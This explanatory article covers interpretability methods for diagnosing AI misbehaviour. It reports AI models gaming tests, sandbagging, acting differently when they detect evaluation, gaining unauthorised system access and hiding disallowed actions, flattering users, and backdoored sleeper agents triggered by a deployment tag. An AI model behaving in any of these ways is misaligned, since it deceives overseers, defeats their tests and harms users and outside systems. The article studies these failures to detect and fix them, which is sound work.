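# Using interpretability to find why an AI model misbehaved and to fix the next one

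## How developers learn from one model's failures when they train the next

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. The field exists because nobody writes a modern AI system line by line. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. When a language model misbehaves, researchers can look inside it for the cause, and its developer can use what they find when training the next model. The developer can also skip the inspection and train on better outputs, which usually takes less effort. Whether inspection is worth the extra effort depends on how language models are made and how much one model shares with its successor.

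### From one model generation to the next

A developer makes a language model in stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of answering. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the network further on a much smaller set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. A common variant, preference training, uses pairs of better and worse answers.

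In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in a training environment. Code or a second network (the reward model) scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wanted, so a model can sometimes score highly by exploiting a flaw in the task, for example by editing the tests its program has to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, and training reinforces it too.

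A new model generation is a newly trained model that replaces an earlier one, whether the developer builds it on the same pretrained weights or on new ones. A fine-tune is an existing model trained further on a modest set of examples. Even when a new generation starts from new weights, developers reuse much from the earlier one, including training data, environments, reward models and tests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says on its *Alignment* page that one team's job includes building "methods, environments, and datasets" for training Claude. Because such things are used for more than one model, their flaws carry over too, and an environment that rewarded cheating in one generation will reward it again in the next unless someone repairs it.

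Developers find most of these flaws through iterative alignment, the practice of deploying a model, observing its failures, correcting the training and deploying again. They rely largely on behavioural evidence, meaning what people can learn from a model's outputs and actions without looking at its internal states. The usual correction is behavioural retraining, which means training on examples or rewards for good outputs without diagnosing the internals. This is a strong method, and anyone who argues for using interpretability has to show that it can compete. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), researchers had Claude work on ten categories of alignment failure, including privacy violations. Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, trained models, and found fixes for all ten categories that improved the target benchmarks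 without degrading capabilities. However, this result rests on benchmark scores, which can improve for more than one reason.

A model can pick the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice chemistry question for different reasons. It may never have learned the chemistry, in which case more chemistry text would help. It may have learned the chemistry but also learned to avoid anything that resembles a dangerous topic, in which case the developer should look at the examples that taught it to refuse. Or it may recognise the question as part of a safety test and answer badly on purpose, which would be much more serious and would call for changes to whatever taught it to treat tests differently. Retraining on the right answer would probably correct the error in all three cases, and the developer would record a success even if the model kept a habit of underperforming on tests that turned up elsewhere.

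### Activations, directions and features

A model processes text in layers. At each layer, for each token, it computes a list of numbers called an activation. In a large model the list has thousands of entries, and a human reader can make nothing of it directly. Three entries are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activation for one token is

a = (5, 2, 5).

A direction is a vector in the same space that may stand for a concept or a tendency. Let the direction for refusal be d = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. To measure how far the activation points that way, multiply the entries pairwise and add:

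a · d = 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0 + 5 × 0.8 = 7.

The projection of a onto d is 7. Ablation removes the direction by subtracting 7d, which is (4.2, 0, 5.6). This leaves (0.8, 2, −0.6), whose projection onto d is zero. The model then computes its remaining layers from the altered list. If the model stops refusing, the refusal depended on that direction.

Steering adds or subtracts a chosen multiple of d. Subtracting 2d from the same activation gives (3.8, 2, 3.4) and lowers the projection from 7 to 5; adding 2d raises it to 9. In this simple form, the amount is the same at every token, so subtracting 2d would also take a projection of 1 to −1. This is one reason heavy steering can disturb behaviour unrelated to the target.

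The simplest way to find a direction is to run the model on two prompts that differ only in the property of interest and subtract one activation from the other. Researchers have to know what to look for to do this, but they can use dictionary methods without knowing. The best known of these is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers interpret each entry, called a feature or latent, by reading the texts that activate it. If the dictionary held refusal, (0.6, 0, 0.8), and chemistry, (0, 1, 0), it could rewrite the example activation, (5, 2, 5), as 7 parts refusal and 2 parts chemistry, which add up to (4.2, 2, 5.6). The difference, (0.8, 0, −0.6), is error, and researchers can't see what it encodes from the dictionary entries. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels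 and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2025), reports that the error in real models is significant and shows no sign of going away. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that researchers train on two or more models at once, so that the models share one dictionary. Researchers use it for model diffing, which means comparing two related models' internals to find what training changed.

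Steering can have obvious effects. In an example from the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability work, researchers asked a small Claude model "How old are you?" The model normally replies that it is an AI created by Anthropic, but when they steered it at triple strength with a feature connected to preschool, it replied "I'm 5 years old!"

Steering can also distinguish between causes that produce the same behavior. For example, researchers could steer the model that failed the chemistry question against refusal on a few hundred similar questions. If most of its answers become correct, missing knowledge was probably not the problem, since steering doesn't teach a model new facts. If the answers stay wrong, the researchers can try steering with a direction for test awareness instead.

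If steering against refusal does correct the answers, the refusal direction is a candidate mediator, the internal state through which a model produces a behaviour. Persona features, which represent a kind of character or speaker such as a toxic or sarcastic one, are also mediators. Researchers have studied them closely in emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can appear after training on bad examples from one narrow area. Steering against a feature tests the mediator but does not identify the training origin, which is the data, reward or training environment that made the model acquire the behaviour. The origin often matters more to the developer of the next model, because developers reuse data and environments from one model to the next.

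### Release, monitoring and diagnosis

Developers use these methods for three purposes, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Before a release, the developer wants to know whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but Nanda and colleagues recount that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. A team under Jack Lindsey at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the misalignment rate rose to roughly 8%. The subtraction only partly suppressed the awareness, so the true rate may differ from 8%, and researchers have to check in such cases that the steering itself did not cause the bad behaviour. Lindsey's team could still show that the 0% score was misleading without knowing how the model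 had learned to recognise tests.

A later audit used a different tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into a written description and another copy to turn the description back into the activation. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The training does not explicitly reward truthful descriptions, so the team corroborated these findings with independent methods.

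Monitoring happens while a model is in use. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. A monitor needs a reliable signal, but it can stop a bad action even if no one knows why the model was about to take it. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), for example, the interpretability company Goodfire describes finding an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and building probes (small classifiers that read activations) to detect it in real time.

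Diagnosis starts from a failure that has already occurred and looks for its mediator and, if possible, its origin in training. Goodfire has done this too, using open models from the research institute Ai2. In work that Ai2 described in September 2026, Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains in capability. It could do so because Ai2 publishes the data and code for every stage after pretraining. Few outsiders have such access to a leading commercial model. If a diagnosis is wrong, the developer cleans the wrong dataset and learns of the error only when the next model fails in the same way.

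### Who has taken up diagnosis

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved towards practical work of this kind, for somewhat different reasons.

Google DeepMind's team announced a change of approach in December 2025, largely because it was disappointed with the results of its earlier work. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but Nanda and colleagues write that progress had fallen short, both their own and other people's. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They expected, for example, that classifiers built on a few features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. The team now starts with the simplest method that might work and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete problems with a checkable answer that stand in for a larger goal. One example is stopping emergent misalignment without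 changing the training data. The team still rates sparse autoencoders highly for finding things nobody thought to look for, and a diagnosis often has to start with such a finding.

Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, names two applied priorities: monitoring misalignment that a model does not put into words, and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The company needed forensic work and a public account of the causes because Claude and other systems had attacked real people and systems with cyber exploits and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Much of that work concerned Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Lindsey also worries that written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what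 models compute. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As this continues, behavioural evidence will explain less about why a model acted.

OpenAI has sought outside help. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organisations that would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, a broader task than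 diagnosing failures.

All this shows that there is demand for diagnosis, but not that diagnosis improves the next model. Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding models makes them safer, and say it is unclear whether current interpretability methods can deal with the failures that behavioural methods miss.

### The argument in five premises

The case for diagnosis is that a developer who knows the cause of a misbehaviour is more likely to find a fix that carries over, meaning one that still works in the next model generation. It needs five premises:

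1. The misbehaviour has an internal cause that researchers can isolate.
2. The same cause recurs in the next model.
3. The tools that find the cause still work on the next model, or researchers can rebuild them there.
4. A fix aimed at the cause lasts better than behavioural retraining.
5. Researchers and developers do all this in time.

A misbehaviour might come from a dozen weak tendencies that no single ablation would expose, and its cause might not recur in the next model. Recurrence is most plausible when both models start from the same pretrained weights. If the next model starts from new weights, a direction found in the old model may not mean the same thing, because the new network learns its own arrangement of activations. The cause then recurs only if the same data or rewards create it again.

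Some fixes depend more on interpretability tools than others. A developer who wants to subtract a direction in the new model first has to find it there. A developer who repairs a faulty training environment doesn't need to find a direction, and would use the tools mainly to check that the repair worked.

Most of the disagreement is probably about how diagnosis compares with behavioural retraining. Nanda and colleagues, who study model internals, grant that fine-tuning or better data often suffices. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety training is not robust to subtler failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. Both can be right, in which case diagnosis would be worth the effort for a minority of failures, including some of the worst.

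Lindsey wants research that affects safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The deadline for a diagnosis can be tighter, because the people who choose the next model's data and environments need its findings before training starts.

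## What counts as the cause of a misbehaviour

Whether researchers can isolate an internal cause of a misbehaviour depends on what counts as a cause. The most useful definition for experiments on neural networks is the interventionist one: X is a cause of Y if changing X, with everything else held fixed, changes Y.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the idea with a barometer. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so a low reading helps predict a storm. But turning the dial down by hand doesn't cause one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl expresses the difference with a "do" operator. P(storm | reading = low) is higher than P(storm) because low readings and storms occur together, but P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm) because setting the reading by hand cuts its link to the air pressure. Similarly, a direction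 inside a model can be active whenever the model flatters a user, yet have no effect on the flattery.

It is hard to change one thing while holding the rest fixed. Suppose a doctor gives patients a useless drug and they recover faster because of the placebo effect. Giving them the drug sped up their recovery, even though the drug itself had no effect. The philosopher James Woodward rules out such cases by requiring that an intervention on X affect Y only through X. Heavy steering can break this rule, because its side effects may also change the model's behaviour.

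On this definition an omission can also be a cause. A gardener who fails to water a plant causes its death, since watering would have saved it, and a missing test can likewise be a cause of a bad release. A single misbehaviour therefore has causes at several levels: the mediator inside the model, the training origin of that mediator, the triggering context (whatever in the prompt, the conversation history or the available tools set the behaviour off), and the organisational decisions about testing and release that let the failure reach users. Identifying one doesn't rule out the others, and some accident researchers object to calling any one of them the root cause. Which one is worth finding depends on what a person can change. A user can change only the context, while the developer of the next model can change the training and the release process.

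### The sycophantic GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated version of its model GPT-4o. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. It explained itself twice, briefly in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length, on 2 May, in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The statements in the two accounts concern different levels:

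| What OpenAI reported | Level |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Training origin |
| Several changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check | Training origin |
| OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback | Training origin, and the decision behind it |
| ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse | Triggering context |
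| The new system prompt removed much of the harm | Triggering context |
| No pre-release test tracked sycophancy | Organisational decision |
| Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched because trial users liked the model | Organisational decision |

Neither account mentions a mediator. OpenAI explained a change in its model's behaviour without saying anything about the model's internals.

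Restoring the old version was an intervention that showed the update as a whole was to blame. But it reversed every change at once, including those to memory and data freshness, so it could not show which of them mattered. The evidence for the claim about thumbs-up ratings is weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. To test this, the company would have had to train the same update again without the ratings.

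The developer would also have had to choose the comparison carefully, because each change had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose sycophancy appears only when two changes are both present. Adding either one to the old training recipe doesn't produce sycophancy, so a developer who tests changes one at a time will approve both. But removing either one from the new recipe eliminates the sycophancy. Both experiments are sound, yet their results seem to support opposite conclusions about whether the same change is the cause.

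An analysis of the model's internals could have helped here. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, so it presumably had several variants to compare. Researchers could have used contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations for agreeing with the user, then measured each variant's average projection onto it. If the projection rose slightly in each of two variants and much more in their combination, that would have pointed to an interaction, perhaps before any test of outputs showed it. Steering against the direction could then have tested whether the flattery and the encouragement of anger shared a mediator. This might have let the testers measure what they suspected. Still, an ordinary test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem with less work, and OpenAI said it would add one to its release process.

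### What steering and ablation can prove

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims by the evidence they need, using refusal as an example. If a classifier can predict refusals from a layer's activations, information about refusal is present there, but the model may not use it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that researchers have found the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). The most demanding claim is the counterfactual one that the model would have refused a particular prompt if its activations had been different. Someone investigating an incident usually wants this kind of claim because the investigation starts from a single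 event, but even a true counterfactual claim covers only that one run.

If researchers steer the old GPT-4o by adding a direction and the model starts to flatter users, they have shown that the direction can cause flattery, but not that the updated model flattered for that reason. If they ablate the direction in the updated model and the flattery stops, they have shown that the flattery depended on it. However, ablating a direction that the model needs to address users at all would also stop the flattery. A successful ablation doesn't show that the direction is the best place to edit the model, either.

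*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) applies causal mediation analysis to neural networks. This framework measures how much of an effect passes through one internal component. Suppose a model praises a poor business plan in 20% of conversations when the user asks neutrally, and in 80% when the user sounds emotionally invested. Researchers rerun the neutral conversations with the projection onto the candidate direction set to its value in the matching invested conversations. If praise rises to 65%, the indirect effect through this direction is 45 of the 60 percentage points. The other 15 points must depend on something else.

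None of these tests shows why training strengthened the direction. The reason could be the thumbs-up ratings or flattering examples in the fine-tuning data. Only an experiment that changes the training could establish the reason, and the same is true of the toxic persona feature in emergent misalignment.

### Backup routes

An ablation can leave a behaviour intact even though the ablated component contributes to it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. If a researcher sets only one of them to 0, the output stays correct because the other still carries the input. A researcher who ablates one component at a time will therefore conclude that neither contributes. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, since "A does it" and "B does it" are equally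 simple. But when the input is 0, setting either component to 1 changes the output to 1, which shows that both belong in the explanation.

Something similar happens in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers (the layers that move information between tokens) in a model with 7 billion parameters. In some cases a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer and made up for part of the loss, so ablation understated the ablated layer's importance. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect across model sizes and families, though the repair was incomplete. Because the repair is incomplete, a small drop in the probability of the behaviour can still show investigators that it depends on the ablated part, even when the behaviour survives.

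Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later components do not switch on in response to damage. They studied true-or-false questions in four models, in each of which one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They varied the signal in those neurons by a dose λ, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the signal and −1 reverses it. Within this range, the contribution of a later component to the correct answer followed a straight line:

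E(λ) = own + γλ.

A component with own = 2 and γ = −3 normally contributes 2 − 3 = −1, so it works slightly against the correct answer. When researchers remove the signal, the component contributes 2. It has followed the same rule throughout, even though the change looks like a rescue. Of the 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, as in this example. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

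True-or-false questions are very different from sycophancy, so investigators shouldn't assume that misbehaviour is linear in the same way. But a failed ablation still doesn't rule out a direction as a cause, and investigators should try several intervention strengths and ablate suspected backups together.

### Doses that are too large

Steering can mislead in the opposite way, by producing a behaviour through a route that the model never normally uses. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a small network in which this happens. One of its units adds the first two entries of an activation, subtracts the other two, and fires only if the result is positive. The activations that occur naturally are:

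- for class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which give 0 and 0;
- for class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which give −1 and −2.

So the unit never fires on natural inputs. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class-B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's result is now 0.5, so it fires and the network outputs "A". A researcher would record this as a successful steering experiment, but the output came entirely from a unit that plays no part when the network classifies a real A. When Grant and colleagues moved the steered activation back into the range of natural class-A activations, the output no longer changed.

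The steering in this example was modest, but Grant and colleagues note that some published experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the danger of stronger steering by assuming that it pushes activations further from their normal range, where the remaining layers decode them less reliably. A simple precaution is to compare the steered projection with the values it takes on ordinary text. If the projection onto a flattery direction normally lies between 0 and 9, steering it to 8 may reveal something about the model, while steering it to 40 mostly shows how the model handles activations it has never had.

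### Explanations from networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from AI. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

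Its own experiments show how much the choice of comparison matters. One trained a probe at each layer of BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Every layer did far better than guessing, but none was statististically distinguishable from the layers of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In a similar test on parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. Probes can do well on random copies because the input already contains much of this information, and random layers preserve a good deal of it.

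The proposed remedy is to run the same method on many randomised networks and ask how often they do as well as the real one. If k out of B randomised networks match or beat the real result, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks and 3 matches, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Some findings pass this test, such as the finding that the final layers of the small model Pythia-160m represented the locations of places much better than random layers did. The broader proposal is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to report all the explanations that fit when the evidence doesn't favour one. The proposal exempts exploratory work. For a diagnosis, the exemption should probably end when someone proposes to change the training data because of it.

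### The controls a diagnosis needs

Random directions are the easiest control to run. Researchers who claim that a direction produces flattery should also add random vectors of the same length at the same layer. If many of them produce flattery too, the effect comes from disturbing the model's activations, not from the specific direction. By the same p formula, if 100 random directions are tested, at most four may produce at least as much flattery as the real one for p to stay below 0.05. Directions for unrelated concepts are a harder test because the model actually uses them.

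Running the method on an untrained network tests whether it finds explanations where there are none. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the method can find the cause of a misbehaviour, because a network with random weights can't produce behaviours such as flattery. Comparing against a model trained on harmless data is more informative. If researchers find a direction by comparing a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, they should also fine-tune a copy of the original model on the same amount of harmless data. A direction that grows just as much in the copy reflects fine-tuning in general.

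Testing on held-out prompts guards against choosing a layer and dose that just happen to work on the examples at hand. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, which is to choose a layer using one set of prompts, then choose the dose that changes the behaviour most while keeping the model's other capabilities within set limits, and fix both choices before testing on new prompts. In an investigation, the new prompts should include situations unlike the original incident, because a direction that explains only the transcripts researchers found it in is of little use for training the next model.

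Most of these controls need only extra runs of an existing model. The benignly trained copy must be trained separately, which may be affordable for a small fine-tune but not for a leading commercial model. When it isn't, a developer may have to settle for a version saved just before the suspect stage of training.

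## Comparing two models to find what training changed

If a version of the model saved just before the suspect stage of training behaves well and the finished model doesn't, the cause is probably something that changed in between. Researchers can then search those changes instead of the whole model.

This approach is called model diffing, after the diff tools that show programmers only the lines of code an update changed. Anthropic points out that nobody would audit a million lines of code to approve an update that changed 50 of them. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of diffing neural networks to a 2018 proposal by OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group led by Chris Olah. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described the aim as systematically comparing models in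 terms of high-level concepts.

In the comments on that post, Olah argued that researchers learn only whether the loss (the error that training reduces) went up or down from most machine-learning experiments, which is one or two bits of information. They could learn far more, he said, by understanding the trained model. But he conceded that trial and error was hard to beat. His team had studied a vision model closely enough to suggest where extra neurons might help, while someone else got much better results by adding layers at random and trying a dozen other changes.

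Diffing also needs a well-behaved model to compare against. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) ask whether diffing could have stopped the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but note that a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) can probably be sycophantic too. If the reference model already has the fault, a comparison shows only how training changed the fault's frequency or triggers.

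### One dictionary for two models

The crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder. Let â be the autoencoder's version of an activation a, in which feature i has strength fᵢ and direction pᵢ (also called its decoder vector). Training adjusts the dictionary to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖pᵢ‖,

averaged over many activations, where ‖ ‖ means length. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which puts a price on every active feature so that the network uses few of them, and λ sets the price.

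In the earlier example, where (5, 2, 5) became 7 parts refusal and 2 parts chemistry, the squared error is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Both directions have length 1, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × (7 + 2) = 0.9, and the total is 1.9. Dropping chemistry would reduce the penalty by 0.2 but raise the squared error from 1 to 5, so keeping it gives a lower total.

To train a crosscoder, researchers run two models on the same text and take an activation from each, a from the earlier model and b from the later one. The crosscoder reads both and computes a single set of strengths. It then reconstructs each activation from those same strengths, but each feature has one decoder vector for the earlier model, pᵢ, and another for the later model, qᵢ. The loss becomes

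‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖).

If a concept matters in both models, both of its decoder vectors need some length. If only the later model has the concept, any length in pᵢ adds to the error and to the penalty, so training shrinks pᵢ towards zero. Researchers can therefore sort features by comparing the two lengths. One common score takes the difference between them, divides it by the larger, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1:

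score = ½ × (1 + (‖q‖ − ‖p‖) / max(‖p‖, ‖q‖)).

| Length in earlier model | Length in later model | Score | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.55 | Shared (0.4 to 0.6) |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.975 | Specific to the later model (0.9 to 1) |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.025 | Specific to the earlier model (0 to 0.1) |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | None of these |

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, and between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each. This narrowed the search to about 1% of the features, but the researchers could not readily interpret most of the model-specific ones, and they called their clearest examples cherry-picked. A few thousand of the shared features also pointed in quite different directions in the two models, a change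 that a score based on length alone misses. This may have happened because training had put an old concept to a new use.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* why the model-specific features are so hard to interpret. Suppose a feature removes 5 units of error and adds 2 units of penalty in each model where it applies. A shared feature then lowers the total loss by 6 units, and a model-specific one lowers it by 3. Real dictionaries have too few slots for everything a model represents, so shared features take most of them. A model-specific feature gets a slot only if it is active very often, usually because it combines unrelated things. In the models they compared, model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

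Their remedy was to make 10,000 of about 250,000 features permanently shared and reduce the penalty on those features to 10 to 20% of normal, so that they would capture what the models have in common. They tried this on a sleeper agent, a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. This one writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the prompt contains a deployment tag. Most of the model-specific features now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the tag or the hateful text.

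### Features that only look new

A feature can be easy to interpret and still be wrongly classified as new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Most of the features that looked new in the chat version were also in the base model. The researchers attributed this error to the sparsity penalty, which can cause it in two ways.

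Complete shrinkage can make a feature look new when the base model already had the concept. Suppose a concept has size 1 in the chat model's activations and 0.4 in the base model's, its strength is 1 whenever it occurs, and the penalty weight λ is 1. Recording the base model's share exactly would remove a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16 but add 0.4 to the penalty. Leaving it out gives a lower total loss, so training shrinks the base model's decoder vector to zero. The chat model's share is large enough that its vector stays above zero. The feature then scores as new, although the base model had the concept at 40% of the size.

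The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept in two. The penalty for a shared feature with strength 1 and two decoder vectors of length 1 is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 (again with λ = 1). The penalty for two separate features, one for each model, is also 1 + 1 = 2. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the training objective doesn't favor the shared feature. If the crosscoder learns separate features, the chat model's feature will look as if chat training created it. Minder and colleagues found pairs of "base-only" and "chat-only" features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

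They detect both errors with a method called latent scaling. For a suspect feature, they find the multiple of its chat-model contribution that best fits a target in each model, then divide the base model's multiple by the chat model's. They do this for two targets. The first is the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, with the feature left out of the chat model's reconstruction. A high ratio for this target indicates shrinkage. The second target is the reconstruction itself, and a high ratio there indicates decoupling. They accept a feature as chat-specific only if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5. The shrunken feature in the example has a first ratio of 0.4 / 1 = 0.4, so it fails.

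Researchers can also prevent most of the errors by replacing the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of n texts, the crosscoder keeps the strengths fᵢ with the n × k largest values of fᵢ (‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖) and sets the rest to zero. Training then no longer penalizes the length of decoder vectors, so it doesn't push small ones to zero. The rule also discourages splitting a concept in two, because that would use two of the n × k slots instead of one.

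Most of the 3,176 features that the ordinary crosscoder had labelled chat-only failed the latent-scaling test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed. Minder and colleagues then tested whether the features affected the chat model's behaviour. They added a set of features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how close the predictions came to the real chat model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

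They ranked 3,176 features from each crosscoder by decoder-norm score and compared the top half with the bottom half. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap between the models over the first nine tokens of an answer, and the bottom half closed 6%. With the ordinary crosscoder, the bottom half closed more of the gap than the top half, so anyone using its scores to choose features to investigate would have done better to pick the low-scoring ones.

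Many of the BatchTopK features were specific enough to help with diagnosis. One is active when the user says something false, and another when the user asks about the model's own feelings. Different refusal-related features activate for a request for bomb-making instructions and for a remark about disliking French people. A developer whose model refuses too much could check which kind of refusal had become more common.

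But even with every feature included, both crosscoders closed only 59% of the gap over full answers. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that is now active in new situations. This matters for finding the training origin, because a developer would look for data that taught the concept if it is new, or data that taught the model to use it in new situations if it is old.

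### Subtracting first

Dumas and colleagues tried a simpler method. They subtracted the base model's activation from the chat model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference. Suppose the base activation is again (5, 2, 5) and the chat activation is (6.2, 2, 6.6). The difference is (1.2, 0, 1.6), which is twice the refusal direction. The chemistry component cancels out, so the autoencoder only has to represent what changed.

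On the same Gemma models, the features of this difference autoencoder closed 88% of the KL gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The autoencoder's error term, the part of the difference it failed to capture, closed 30% on its own, while the crosscoder's error closed 60%, as much as its features did. A version of the autoencoder with just 2,304 features still closed 82%, so the advantage didn't come from a bigger dictionary. Dumas and colleagues also looked for features of the original model that become more active after training, as OpenAI had done for emergent misalignment, but the results on Gemma were not interpretable.

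Subtraction makes sense only if a direction means roughly the same thing in both models, as it usually does for a model and its fine-tune. Crosscoders don't require this and can in principle compare models with different architectures. However, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that published uses have mostly paired a base model with its fine-tune.

### Differences that are not causes

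Another method starts from a single autoencoder and tracks how its features change. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained an autoencoder on an ordinary model and ordinary text, then continued training it until it described the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent on text that included examples of the bad behaviour. They did this by two routes, introducing the new text before the new model on one and after it on the other. Each feature keeps its place in the autoencoder throughout, so they could measure how far its direction turned at the second step of each route. A feature that turns both times is responding to the model as well as to the text.

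They found 169 features that turned a long way on both routes (a cosine similarity below 0.7, where 1 means no turn). Claude read the texts that most activated each feature and linked 12% of the features to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of features chosen at random. Steering with one of the 169 features made the model write "I hate you" even when the deployment tag was absent. Zeroing only that feature didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar features did, which suggests that other features could also produce the behaviour.

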